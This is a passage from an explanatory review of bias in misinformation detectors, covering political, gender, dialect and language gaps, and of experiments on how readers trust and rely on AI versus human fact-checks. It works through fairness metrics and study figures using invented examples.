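Researchers have found that detectors make more errors on dialects of English, on some other languages, and on news from countries missing from the training data. The evidence of political bias is weaker than it looks. In one large test, a detector flagged right-leaning news far more often than left-leaning news, but it was mostly reproducing its training labels, and two websites supplied most of the right-leaning articles labelled "fake". Changing a speaker's gender has only a small net effect on verdicts.

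### Three measures that can disagree

Suppose a detector checks posts from two groups of people, A and B. Researchers can compare how it treats them in several ways:

> difference in accuracy = accuracy for B − accuracy for A
>
> disparate impact = share of B's posts that pass ÷ share of A's posts that pass
>
> difference in false positive rates = share of B's true posts flagged − share of A's true posts flagged

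A post passes if the detector does not flag it. When two groups' posts pass at the same rate, the difference between their pass rates is 0 and the ratio is 1. *Toward Fairness in Misinformation Detection Algorithms* (Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues, 2022) borrows the ratio measure, called disparate impact, from US discrimination law, where a ratio below 0.8 counts as a sign of bias regardless of intent.

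These measures can conflict when the share of posts that are false differs between the groups. In this invented example, 20% of A's posts and 50% of B's are false, and the detector correctly classifies 90% of true posts and 90% of false posts in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True posts | 80 | 50 |
| False posts | 20 | 50 |
| True posts flagged | 8 | 5 |
| False posts flagged | 18 | 45 |
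| Posts that pass | 74 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |

Accuracy and false positive rates are identical, but disparate impact is 50 ÷ 74, or 0.68, which fails the 0.8 test. A detector that never made a mistake would do even worse, at 50 ÷ 80, or 0.63. The reason is visible in the formula for the share of posts that pass:

> share that passes = (1 − b) × (1 − f) + b × m

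Here b is the base rate, f is the false positive rate and m is the share of false posts the detector misses. If the two groups have the same f and m but different b, the share of posts that passes must differ between them, unless the detector is so poor that a false post is as likely to pass as a true one.

Letting 24 more of B's posts pass would bring disparate impact to 1. Only five of B's flagged posts are true, so at least 19 of the 24 would be false. Accuracy for B would fall from 90% to 76% at best. In that case, none of B's true posts would be flagged, while A's false positive rate would still be 10%.

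For someone whose true post gets flagged, the false positive rate is the relevant measure, but it depends on the ground truth. If the training labels wrongly mark many of group B's true posts as false, flagging those posts counts as a success, and the false positive rate doesn't show the unfairness. Disparate impact ignores the labels, so labeling errors can't hide the unfairness in this way, but it also can't be used to distinguish an unfair detector from a group that posts more falsehoods.

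### A detector that repeated its labels

Park and colleagues used about 102,000 articles from 24 US publishers, with source-level labels for reliability ("real" or "fake") from NewsGuard and for political leaning from BuzzFeed. Their best detector was a random forest using counted features, such as headline length and neutrality of tone. Random forests are old technology now, but the study still illustrates well how labels can produce a political gap.

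The detector matched 87.85% of the labels, and its accuracy was nearly the same for left-leaning articles (87.0%) and right-leaning ones (88.3%). But right-leaning articles were only 60% as likely as left-leaning ones to be classified as "real" (a disparate impact of 0.60).

The researchers mention that a skew in the labels might explain this, which can be checked using their list of publishers. Of the 37,495 left-leaning articles, 26,768 (71%) are labeled "real", compared with 25,445 (39%) of the 65,095 right-leaning articles. The ratio of those shares is 0.55, so a detector that reproduced every label perfectly would have had a lower disparate impact ratio than the actual detector.

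The other detectors in the study fit this explanation. If the gap comes from the labels, a detector that learns the labels well should also learn the gap. Park and colleagues tested five types of detector, and the random forest was the most accurate and had the worst disparate impact. The two that were right only about 64% of the time had the best, at 0.73 and 0.74.

The study does not report false positive rates, but they can be estimated from its other figures. The published ratio and difference imply that the detector passed about 64% of left-leaning articles and 39% of right-leaning ones. Combining these rates with the labels and the accuracy for each side gives a false positive rate of roughly 14% for the left and 16% for the right. Measured against its own ground truth, the detector wrongly flagged the two sides about equally often.

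Two websites, Drudge Report and Instapundit, supplied 34,363 of the 39,650 right-leaning articles labelled "fake", or 87%. Without them, 83% of the right's articles would be labelled "real", compared with 71% of the left's, and the ratio would rise from 0.55 to 1.16. A detector trained on the remaining 22 publishers might well have flagged the left more often. Drudge Report is also hard to label as a whole because it mainly links to other publishers' stories.

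### What the correction did

Park and colleagues then applied a correction called reject option classification, which changes only verdicts near the threshold, where the detector's confidence is lowest. It labels borderline articles from right-leaning publishers "real" and those from left-leaning publishers "fake".

The table shows the published results, with estimated error rates calculated in the same way as before.

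| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.85% | 82.67% |
| Disparate impact | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| "Real" left-leaning articles flagged | about 14% | about 22% |
| "Real" right-leaning articles flagged | about 16% | about 1% |
| "Fake" right-leaning articles missed | about 9% | about 26% |

Park and colleagues consider the improvement in disparate impact worth the loss of five points of accuracy. But the estimates suggest that the correction also opened a gap of about 20 points between false positive rates that had been almost equal, much as it would in the invented example, and let through nearly three times as many of the right's "fake" articles.

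The correction has another drawback that these numbers don't measure. The original detector never used a publisher's politics, but the corrected one must use them to decide borderline cases. Two articles with the same score can therefore receive opposite verdicts because one comes from the left and the other from the right. A platform that did this openly would have trouble defending it to either side.

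### Bias to remove, or a difference to report?

One reason to treat the 0.60 as bias is that the labels themselves may be unfair, in which case matching them doesn't make the detector fair. Park and colleagues compare the labels to college admission test scores, which can look objective while reflecting earlier injustices. The researchers also argue that conservatives, many of whom already distrust fact-checkers and platforms, are unlikely to accept a detector that passes left-leaning news far more often.

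But publishers on the left and right may differ in how much false news they publish. Park and colleagues cite research that found more fake news in right-leaning channels. If that is correct, a detector could equalize pass rates only by letting more of the right's false articles through or flagging more of the left's true ones. Leaving the verdicts alone and publishing each side's pass rates and error rates would be more honest. Unequal pass rates don't prove unfairness when the underlying articles differ, and neither does a politician's higher tally of False ratings.

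Better labels would help decide between these readings, and some of the same researchers later produced them. For *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*, Park, Mergerson and colleagues (2023) drew 1,000 articles from the same collection, split equally between left and right and between "real" and "fake" publishers. Two journalism doctoral students, one a former fact-checker, read the articles and checked their claims. They dropped articles that were neutral, unverifiable or not about US politics, which left 706.

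The source-level labels matched the new labels only 51% of the time. On both the left and the right, about 68% of the articles from "fake" publishers were mostly true. Of the 12 articles from Drudge Report, 11 were mostly true. That sample is tiny, but it hardly supports labelling nearly 19,000 of the site's articles "fake". Among "real" publishers, about 12% of the articles from the left and 36% of those from the right were at least partly false, although more than half of the right's articles came from one site, News Busters.

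Overall, 80% of the liberal articles and 64% of the conservative ones were mostly true, a ratio of 0.80. A gap remained after the articles had been read one by one, but it was far smaller than in the original labels, where the ratio was 0.55. The new ratio shouldn't be applied to American news in general, because the articles came from ten days in February 2018 and the sample deliberately contained as many articles from unreliable publishers as from reliable ones. The new "fake" label also covered 169 articles that mixed true and false claims and only 21 that were mostly false, so most "fake" verdicts fell in the middle of the scale, where even professionals often disagree.

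The 0.60 is therefore poor evidence for either side. It reflects how someone rated a few websites, and correcting the detector's output did not change those ratings. Relabelling the two largest sites article by article would have been a better first step.

The new labels also produced a puzzle. A random forest trained on them had a disparate impact of 1.03, almost perfect, yet its accuracy was 81.5% for left-leaning articles and 65.9% for right-leaning ones. Park, Mergerson and colleagues treat the gap of 15.6 points as political bias. But software that called every article true would have been right about 80% of the left's articles and 64% of the right's, a gap of 16 points, with a disparate impact of exactly 1. The detector seems to have done little more than that. Its overall accuracy was 74.5%, and calling everything true would have scored 73%. (The researchers give this baseline as 58.9%,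 apparently because they swapped two of the counts for right-leaning articles.)

A different correction, which gives the features similar distributions for left- and right-leaning publishers, cut the accuracy gap to 2.4 points and slightly raised overall accuracy, to 75.2%. Judging from these figures, accuracy fell from 81.5% to about 76% for left-leaning publishers and rose to about 74% for right-leaning ones. Much of the reduction in the gap therefore came from lower accuracy for left-leaning publishers.

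### Does the speaker's gender matter?

Left-leaning and right-leaning articles differ in many ways besides politics, so the cause of a gap between them is hard to isolate. To test for gender bias, researchers can keep a statement the same and change only the speaker's stated gender. Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi did this in *Unequal Verdicts* (August 2026) with 8,243 statements from the LIAR collection. They gave each statement three versions of the speaker's job title, such as "Assembly Member", "Assemblyman" and "Assemblywoman", and required six LLMs to answer "true" or "false" to each version.

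The share of statements that received inconsistent verdicts ranged from 9.8% for Qwen-3 14B to 35.1% for Llama-3.2 3B. For example, GPT-4.1 Mini usually rated the claim that illegal immigration costs a state's taxpayers over $3 billion a year as true when an assemblyman made it, but as false when an assemblywoman or assembly member did.

Some of this inconsistency may not come from gender, because LLMs can also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. Chalehchaleh and colleagues ran every prompt five times with different random seeds, so they had the data to measure this. They report averages and the spread between runs, but not how often a model changed its verdict on an identical prompt. Without that figure, readers cannot tell how much of the 9.8% or the 35.1% is due to gender.

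Random variation could plausibly account for much of the inconsistency. The small Qwen model that Pavlíček and colleagues tested changed 6.8% of its verdicts when they repeated identical requests. If three true/false answers are not all the same, exactly two of the three pairs disagree, so the share of inconsistent statements is 1.5 times the average disagreement between pairs. A random change rate of 6.8% would therefore make 10.2% of statements inconsistent, slightly more than Qwen-3 14B's total. The models and tasks were different, so this only illustrates how large the effect could be.

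Random changes should mostly cancel out when researchers count which gender gets more "false" verdicts, which makes the direction of the changes better evidence of bias. The differences were small and ran both ways:

| Model | Difference in "false" verdicts between male and female titles |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 2.3 points more for men |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.3 points more for men |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 2.2 points more for men |
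| Phi-4 14B | 0.8 points more for women |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.7 points more for women |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | no significant difference |

A gap of 2.3 points means 23 extra "false" verdicts per thousand statements. That would matter on a platform judging millions of posts, but it is much smaller than the headline range suggests. All six models are small or older, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

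GPT-4.1 Mini gave a different answer under the neutral title than under the other two for 7.4% of statements. The male title was the exception for 3.0% and the female title for 3.5%. Chance would make the three rates about equal, so the difference does not look random. Chalehchaleh and colleagues suggest that mentioning gender explicitly triggers the model's safety training and makes its answers more consistent. A simpler possibility is that "Male U.S. Representative" and "Female U.S. Representative" are both unusual phrases, and that the model responded to the wording.

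Gender can also enter through the training data. Of the 110 LIAR statements whose speakers originally had a female job title, 57% were labelled false, compared with 44% of the 452 whose speakers had a male title. A detector trained on speakers' titles as well as statements could turn that small, accidental difference into a rule. *Tracing Bias for Fairer Content-Based Misinformation Detection* (Chalehchaleh et al., Web Conference 2025) found stark gender and geographical skews, on average, across the collections it examined, with men overrepresented. Models trained on versions of the data with altered demographic details gave fairer results. This kind of correction is made before training, so the detector doesn't need information about anyone's gender to give a verdict.

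### News from other parts of the world

Aïmeur and colleagues give bias against non-Western news outlets as an example of what skewed training data could cause, but they did not measure it. Mandava, P and Bhadra (2025), in *News about Global North considered Truthful!*, tested for this kind of bias by training FNDNet, a neural detector from 2020, on the mostly Western news in ISOT and then running it on Indian news.

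| | Trained on ISOT, tested on Indian news | Trained on Indian news, tested on ISOT |
|---|---|---|
| True items flagged | 285 of 890 (32%) | 6 of 890 (0.7%) |
| False items missed | 482 of 937 (51%) | 847 of 937 (90%) |

The detector trained on the ISOT dataset wrongly flagged nearly a third of the true Indian articles and missed half of the false ones. The detector trained on Indian news flagged almost nothing.

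Mandava and colleagues attribute both results to place names. They argue that people pay for fake news mainly to influence local opinion, since an Indian publisher has little to gain by inventing a story about an American candidate. In their Indian data, "United States" appeared in 5.1% of true articles but only 1.2% of false ones. A detector trained on those articles could learn to treat foreign names as a sign of truth, and would then label nearly all American news as true.

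This may be right, but the way the articles were collected could also explain the result. If FNDNet had learned the "Reuters" shortcut that Verma found in ISOT, it would have flagged genuine articles without that word, which presumably include most of the Indian ones. The true and false Indian articles also came from separate collections, so the difference in place names may reflect how people gathered them. Mandava and colleagues don't report how FNDNet did when its training and test articles came from the same country, so we don't know how much of the 32% is due to geography.

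For LLMs, the evidence is more indirect because it comes from ratings of quality, and a well-presented article can still be false. *Geopolitical Parallax* (2025) found that, when rating the same kinds of news, models from Chinese developers gave more weight to new information and description, while models from Western developers gave higher scores for fluency and presentation.

*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models that process both images and text have built-in estimates of how credible particular news brands are. It compared these estimates for only eight outlets with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which it calls "contested and Anglophone-centric". Agreement with those ratings shows that a model matches one professional standard, but it doesn't show how the model would treat a reliable newspaper that the raters have never assessed.

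Adding a search may not fix this either. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) reports that language models there use less local and less diverse news than search engines do. If the Millbrook water case had happened in a small Latin American town, the only report might be in a local paper, and a model that rarely draws on local papers would have nothing to support the parents' claim.

### Dialects of English

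A true statement should get the same verdict in any dialect. In *DIA-HARM* (April 2026), Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues tested whether this holds for 16 detectors across 50 varieties of English. They took items from nine existing collections and rewrote them with software that applies 189 grammar rules. The rewriting keeps the meaning of each item, so its training label should stay the same. In their Jamaican Creole example, a report that cold weather causes flu becomes "Dem ah say 'cold weather gi yuh flu'".

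The researchers analysed 31,189 errors caused by the rewriting, of which 27,020 (87%) were false positives. Raising the threshold would remove few of these, since the detectors gave 81% of them a confidence above 95%. Twitter posts made up about a third of the test data but 72% of the false positives, so the problem was worst in the kind of text that ordinary people write.

That total combines detectors that behaved very differently. Those trained only on standard English lost 1.4 to 3.6 points of F1 on texts by human writers. For 33 of the 50 dialects, the larger change was an increase in missed falsehoods, by 1.4 points on average. Speakers of those dialects would get less protection from misinformation but few extra false flags.

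Training on dialect text raised RoBERTa's F1 from 87% to 97%, but across the detectors it increased the average false positive rate by 4.7 points compared with standard English. Training on dialect and standard text together increased it by 11.3 points. A developer who looked only at F1 could therefore approve a new version that flags more true posts by dialect speakers than the old one.

LLMs without special training flagged more true items in every dialect tested, with an average increase of 8.3 points. These were small models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and some of the results are inconsistent. Mistral-7B reportedly missed 99.3% of the false items in dialect but had a macro F1 of 78%, even though a model that misses nearly every false item can't score much above 50%.

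The larger uncertainty is whether the rewritten texts resemble what people write. Lucas and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound, because real dialects also differ in vocabulary and style. But the rewriting rules can also produce phrases like "that most worst place" in a formal news report, and a detector might flag that mixture without flagging a real Jamaican speaker's post. Nobody has been able to check, because no collection of misinformation written by dialect speakers exists yet.

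### Other languages

*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight open models on the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. It measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen true claim higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average AUROC was 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages.

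Most of that gap came from the two smallest models. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.857 in English but 0.523 in Arabic, so its Arabic verdicts were little better than guesses. Mistral-7B fell from 0.834 in English to 0.646 in Portuguese. Qwen2.5-32B scored nearly the same across languages, and slightly higher in German, Polish and Russian than in English. But a larger model doesn't always perform evenly across languages, as DeepSeek-67B scored only 0.642 in Arabic.

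A model with a lower AUROC is worse at separating true claims from false ones, so it flags more true claims, misses more false ones, or both. Of the claims a model judged correctly in English, it misjudged an average of 15.7% in another language. The test was probably easier than real use because it used translated statements of fact rather than posts people had written in those languages.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether the models lacked the information needed to judge a claim or failed to use it. An LLM converts each claim into a list of thousands of numbers, and its last step turns that list into a verdict. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict whether a claim was true from the numbers partway through the model. Outside English, the probe scored 0.910, while the models' own verdicts scored 0.823. The models contained much of the necessary information,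 but their last step was not using it properly.

Their toy example shows how this can happen. The last step uses only the first number in a pair. In English, true claims have a first number of 2 and false ones −2, so the verdicts are correct. In Arabic, true claims sit at (4, 7) and (6, 7), and false ones at (4, 3) and (6, 3), so only the second number separates them. Subtracting the Arabic average, (5, 5), and rotating the points 90 degrees clockwise moves the true claims to (2, 1) and (2, −1) and the false ones to (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The last step then classifies them correctly, as it does the English claims.

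The researchers' correction, called RoSh, does the same with the full lists of numbers:

> corrected numbers = (original numbers − average for the language) × rotation + average for English

The correction is a rotation, calculated for each language from 750 translated claims and applied at up to three points inside the model. It closed 75% of the gap on average. Llama-3.2-3B's score in Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841, while DeepSeek-67B's rose only from 0.642 to 0.658. English verdicts did not change, because the correction runs only on claims in other languages.

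RoSh reduces errors for the group that had more of them without making results worse for anyone else. This makes it much better than the political correction, which offset one side's flags by adding to the other's. However, RoSh requires access to the model's internals, so a fact-checking group that rents a closed model couldn't apply it.

Fact-checking software has to find evidence as well as judge claims. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models in 20 languages on matching posts to existing fact-checks. The models did better in languages with plenty of training data, such as English. Popular claims also came up too often in the search results, at the expense of less common ones. If someone posts a true but disputed claim in a smaller language, the software is therefore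 less likely to find a fact-check that supports it.

MULTIDISIN, a European project on misinformation in minority languages, adds in its September 2026 policy report that only around a hundred of the world's 7,000 or more languages have a meaningful presence in AI training data. The project's main concern is that falsehoods last longest in the languages that moderators and fact-checkers serve least. Wrongful flags are probably also harder to notice in those languages, because no one can measure a false positive rate without checking which posts were true. Even RoSh needs several hundred claims translated into each language, and these translations are least likely to exist for the languages that most need the correction.

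## How do readers respond when a machine, rather than an expert, says a claim is false?

On average, readers trust AI and human fact-checkers about equally. They also change their beliefs when an AI calls a claim false, even if the AI is wrong, so whether its verdicts help them depends heavily on how often it is right.

### Trust, belief and discernment

Trust is how reliable a reader thinks the checker is, and belief is whether the reader accepts the claim. Discernment is how much more often the reader believes true claims than false ones.

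Suppose readers believe 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, so their discernment, the difference between the two, is 30 points. A checker that called every headline false might lower those figures to 50% and 20%. Belief in false headlines would halve, but discernment would still be 30 points because belief in true headlines would also fall by 20 points.

A warning can make people believe a claim less even if they don't trust its source. Martel and Rand tested fact-checkers' warning labels on false headlines. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, the labels reduced belief by nearly 30% overall, and by 12.9% among people with no trust at all in fact-checkers. A parent who doesn't trust AI might likewise believe the sensational post about Millbrook a little less after an AI called it false.

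### Equal trust for different reasons

Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, compared trust in the two kinds of checker in a preregistered experiment, meaning that they recorded their plan before collecting data. They showed 291 US adults six headlines in simulated social media posts. Each participant saw flags from either an AI or human fact-checkers, with one of three kinds of explanation:

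- An evidence-based flag cited information that contradicted the post.
- A feature-based flag pointed to suspicious wording, much as a detector that counts indicators might.
- An unexplained flag only said that the post was false.

Participants trusted neither the AI nor the expert more overall, because two stereotypes about machines offset each other. They thought AI was more objective and precise than people, which raised their trust, but also that it lacked human judgement, which lowered it. They understood evidence-based flags better than feature-based ones, but evidence-based flags were also more likely to make them think of AI's lack of judgement.

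In Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, Sundar, one of the researchers, says people consider AI good at spotting telltale language and humans better at corroborating evidence from several sources. These beliefs are a poor guide to accuracy. Potthast and colleagues' software could hardly identify false articles from their style, and nearly all of FakeCheckRAG's success came from the documents it retrieved.

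The finding of equal trust is also uncertain, because with about 145 people assessing each kind of checker, the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than a third of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people's ratings vary).

A larger survey found a difference about half that size. Jia and Lee (2024), in *Journalistic interventions matter*, asked 1,003 US adults in March 2022 how effective they considered warning labels from four sources, and how confident they were in them. Averaged on a scale from 1 to 7, the ratings were:

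| Source of the warning label | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.24 |
| News media | 4.12 |
| Algorithms | 4.02 |
| Other users | 3.88 |

Respondents rated warning labels from fact-checkers significantly higher than labels from algorithms or users, but not significantly higher than labels from news media. A respondent's party made more difference than the label's source, with Republicans rating all four kinds lower than Democrats did. Jia and Lee asked for opinions of the labels and did not test whether the labels changed anyone's beliefs. The survey predates ChatGPT, so respondents were probably thinking of something simpler when they rated "algorithms".

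In *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026) found that the 480 participants in their experiment rated AI fact-checks lower in quality than human ones. Participants gave higher ratings when a check was credited to humans and AI working together. Liao and colleagues' two stereotypes could explain why such results vary, since a different topic or description of the AI could make either stereotype more prominent.

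### How ChatGPT caught the false headlines without helping readers

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested ChatGPT 3.5 in March 2023. The model is outdated, but the experiment still shows that a checker can catch most falsehoods without helping readers.

The researchers showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 real political headlines. Half the headlines were true, and equal numbers favoured each party. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Within each group, some participants saw no fact-checks, some saw ChatGPT's answer under every headline, some could click a button to see ChatGPT's answer, and some saw fact-checks written by humans.

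ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called only three true, called four false, and was unsure about 13. The table shows how discernment differed between participants who saw checks and those who saw none.

| Checks | Discernment in belief | Discernment in sharing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, shown to all | −4.5 points | −0.4 points |
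| ChatGPT, on request | −0.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Human | +18.1 points | +9.0 points |

None of the ChatGPT differences was statistically significant. When everyone saw ChatGPT's answers, belief in the four true headlines it called false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. Averaged over the 20 true and 20 false headlines, these changes account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point drop in discernment.

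ChatGPT's 18 correct "false" verdicts did not significantly change belief. Even the human checks did little to reduce belief in false headlines, and 15.6 points of their 18.1-point gain came from greater belief in true ones. In this test, readers benefited mainly from having true headlines confirmed, and ChatGPT confirmed only three. Willingness to share rose by 11.1 points for true headlines that ChatGPT confirmed, but also by 9.8 points for false ones on which its verdict was uncertain.

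It is hard to say why an "unsure" verdict made false headlines more believable. ChatGPT was unsure about 15 headlines, 13 of them true. Readers don't seem to have taken "unsure" as a sign of truth, although that would usually have been right, because their belief in the 13 true headlines did not rise significantly. Since only two of the headlines were false, something particular to those two could also explain the result.

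The 18-point gain reflects clear and correct checks more than the identity of the checker. DeVerna and colleagues did not tell participants that humans had written the human checks. Those checks opened by stating plainly whether the claim was true or false and commented on the publisher's reliability, while ChatGPT often hedged. The researchers also added the human checks a year later, at the request of reviewers, which makes the gain a less reliable measure of the advantage of human checkers.

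When participants could choose whether to open ChatGPT's checks, those who opened a check that correctly flagged a false headline were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who left the check closed. This doesn't show that opening the checks increased belief, because participants may have opened them for headlines they already found plausible.

### A newer model, with a political slant

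In July 2026, He, Horne and Nevo got a very different result in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, using chatbots built on GPT-5.1 and web search. They made a left-leaning and a right-leaning version by restricting which news sites each could search and instructing each to reflect its side's principles.

Each of the 705 American participants rated how much they trusted the information in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. They then questioned a chatbot about each headline and rated it again. These ratings are closer to a measure of belief in the headline than of trust in the checker. In the first experiment, participants used each of the two chatbots for four headlines. In the second, they chose one and used it for all eight. The table shows the average change in rating.

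| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a chatbot wrongly labelled a true headline false, readers' trust in the headline fell by about as much as a correct label raised it. Readers still benefited overall because the chatbots were usually right, correctly labelling 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the chatbot, the experiment and whether the headline was true.

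The set-up helped the chatbots. The false headlines came from fact-checking sites, and the chatbots were instructed to cite such sites where possible, so they could often find a published verdict. Chatbots checking a new claim would probably make more mistakes, and readers might believe those too.

The chatbots' politics mattered surprisingly little. Participants changed their ratings even when they saw the chatbot as leaning the other way. The exception was true headlines that were politically distant from the participant, where trust rose less if the chatbot confirming them also seemed distant than if it seemed moderate. When participants could choose a chatbot, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

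He and colleagues suggest three reasons why their results differ from those of DeVerna and colleagues. DeVerna and colleagues used an older ChatGPT without web search or special instructions for fact-checking, their headlines varied more in age, and their participants saw fixed answers instead of talking to a live chatbot. The first reason probably matters most, because it helps explain why ChatGPT 3.5 confirmed only 15% of true headlines while the newer chatbots confirmed at least 80%.

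The two experiments also measured change differently. Asking the same person before and after makes small changes easier to detect, but it may also encourage people to move towards the answer they were just given. He and colleagues had no group that saw human checks, so their results can't show whether GPT-5.1 persuades people as well as a fact-checker does.

### Does crediting an AI reduce partisan bias?

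Other experiments vary the source that a fact-check cites. Moon and Kahlor (2025), in *Fact-checking in the age of AI*, studied motivated reasoning, which here means rejecting a correction because it conflicts with existing beliefs. Participants read a false post about climate change, nuclear energy or COVID-19 that attacked either Democrats or Republicans. They then read a fact-check that refuted the post and cited either human scientists or AI.

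In the University of Florida's *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online*, participants found false posts more credible when the posts attacked the opposing party. Crediting a fact-check to AI reduced this bias, and participants put less trust in stories that benefited their own party once an AI check had refuted them.

This may have little to do with AI itself. The University of Florida's *Using Alternative Sources to Decrease Partisan Biases in the Fact-Checking Process* (2023) reported a similar reduction when fact-checks were credited to crowdsourcing, so the benefit may come from removing the expert. Every post in Moon and Kahlor's experiment was false and every check was right, so their results show how willing people are to accept a correction, not how well they tell true from false. If crediting a check to AI makes readers less defensive, it could also make them more willing to accept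 a wrong one.

In two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain, Shan, Thatcher and Wattal found that AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and relied more on the reputation of the news source (University of Colorado Boulder, *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives*, 2026).

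That doesn't necessarily contradict Moon and Kahlor. They compared how people treat attacks on their own party with how they treat attacks on the other party, while Shan and colleagues compared progressives with conservatives. Naming an AI as the source could make both sides more even-handed and still persuade progressives more.

The largest of these studies suggests that disclosing AI's involvement does little harm. Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three experiments with 3,978 people. They presented some fact-checks as written by an AI or as human fact-checks that an AI had retrieved automatically. Discernment improved even among participants who did not already have a positive attitude towards AI. In some cases, Republicans saw less political bias in a check when they knew that AI was involved.

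Readers' responses may also depend on the subject of the claim. In *Balancing Artificial Intelligence and Human Expertise*, Kim and Lee (2025) ran an experiment in South Korea and the United States that compared responses to AI and human checks of both hard news, such as politics, and soft news, such as entertainment. They suggest that AI checks may be more effective for straightforward hard news, where readers value objectivity, and human checks for soft news, which involves more subjective judgements. This division would also match the performance of DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2, which did worse on entertainment stories than on hard news in Lai's test of May 2026.

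### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe how people act on a verdict, so someone can say they distrust an AI and still over-rely on it.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, measured both over-reliance and under-reliance on verdicts from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model. They gave 208 people eight claims each, half of them with wrong verdicts, and asked them to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. Participants could open the evidence with one click. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Declining a correct verdict is only mild under-reliance here, since asking for more research is often sensible.

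People also used more of the model's verdicts when they were given with high certainty (63%) than with low certainty (47%). The researchers had balanced certainty across correct and incorrect verdicts, so a high-certainty verdict was no more likely to be right.

Warren and colleagues report that participants who trusted the system more also followed its advice more, with a correlation of 0.43, but they report negative correlations within all three groups that make up the sample. The groups followed the advice at very similar rates, so these figures can't all be right, and the experiment is weak evidence about how trust affects reliance.

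In other settings, people err more by ignoring good AI advice than by following bad advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When the AI disagreed with a person, the person adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong.

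The AI correctly disagreed with people in 21% of cases and wrongly disagreed in 13%. In 1,000 decisions, people would stick to a wrong answer about 139 times despite correct advice, and give up a right answer about 26 times because of wrong advice. Under-reliance on the AI would cause roughly five times as many wrong decisions as over-reliance.

Only two of the ten datasets concern misinformation, and some of the others come from trained doctors. People who already have an answer tend to keep it, but a reader who has no idea whether Millbrook's water contained lead has much less basis for resisting a verdict. The study by He and colleagues also measured shifts on a scale, and someone can move a whole point towards a wrong verdict without fully accepting it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who read explanations written by an LLM relied more on its answers and were worse at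 detecting wrong ones.

### Why a reliable checker's mistakes are more persuasive

It is reasonable to give more weight to a checker that is usually right, but this also makes each of its mistakes more convincing. Suppose a parent thinks there is a 60% chance that the sensational post about Millbrook is true. The post is true, but a checker calls it false. If the checker is right about a share *a* of both true and false claims, Bayes' rule gives the parent's new estimate:

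> chance the post is true = 0.6 × (1 − a) / [0.6 × (1 − a) + 0.4 × a]

The table shows the result for four checkers. It also shows the effect if every mistake a checker would make on 100 true claims lowered belief by the same amount.

| Checker is right | Parent's new estimate | Fall per mistake | Mistakes on 100 true claims | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 10 points | 40 | 400 points |
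| 75% | 33% | 27 points | 25 | 667 points |
| 90% | 14% | 46 points | 10 | 457 points |
| 99% | 1.5% | 58.5 points | 1 | 58.5 points |

The parent is reasoning correctly in every row. A mistake by the 90% checker lowers belief more than four times as far as one by the 60% checker. Improving a checker from 60% to 75% even increases the total damage from its mistakes on true claims, because readers now have better grounds to believe it. (Its correct verdicts also become more persuasive, so readers can still gain overall.)

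The calculation assumes that readers know how accurate the checker is, which they usually don't. In three experiments with 1,313 people, Horne and Nevo (2025), in *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, found that readers relied on warning labels even when the labels were wrong. They argue that people learned to rely on labels written by humans, which were mostly right, and may carry the habit over to less accurate systems. If the parent treated the 60% checker as a 90% one, each of its 40 mistakes would lower belief by 46 points instead of 10, for a total fall of about 1,830 points instead of 400.

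Regular use may not correct this. In September 2026, *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* reported that people generally trusted accurate health information more than inaccurate information, but the difference was smaller among those who depended more on generative AI. This is a correlation, and it may arise because people who are less careful about accuracy are more likely to become dependent on AI.

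### Limits of the experiments

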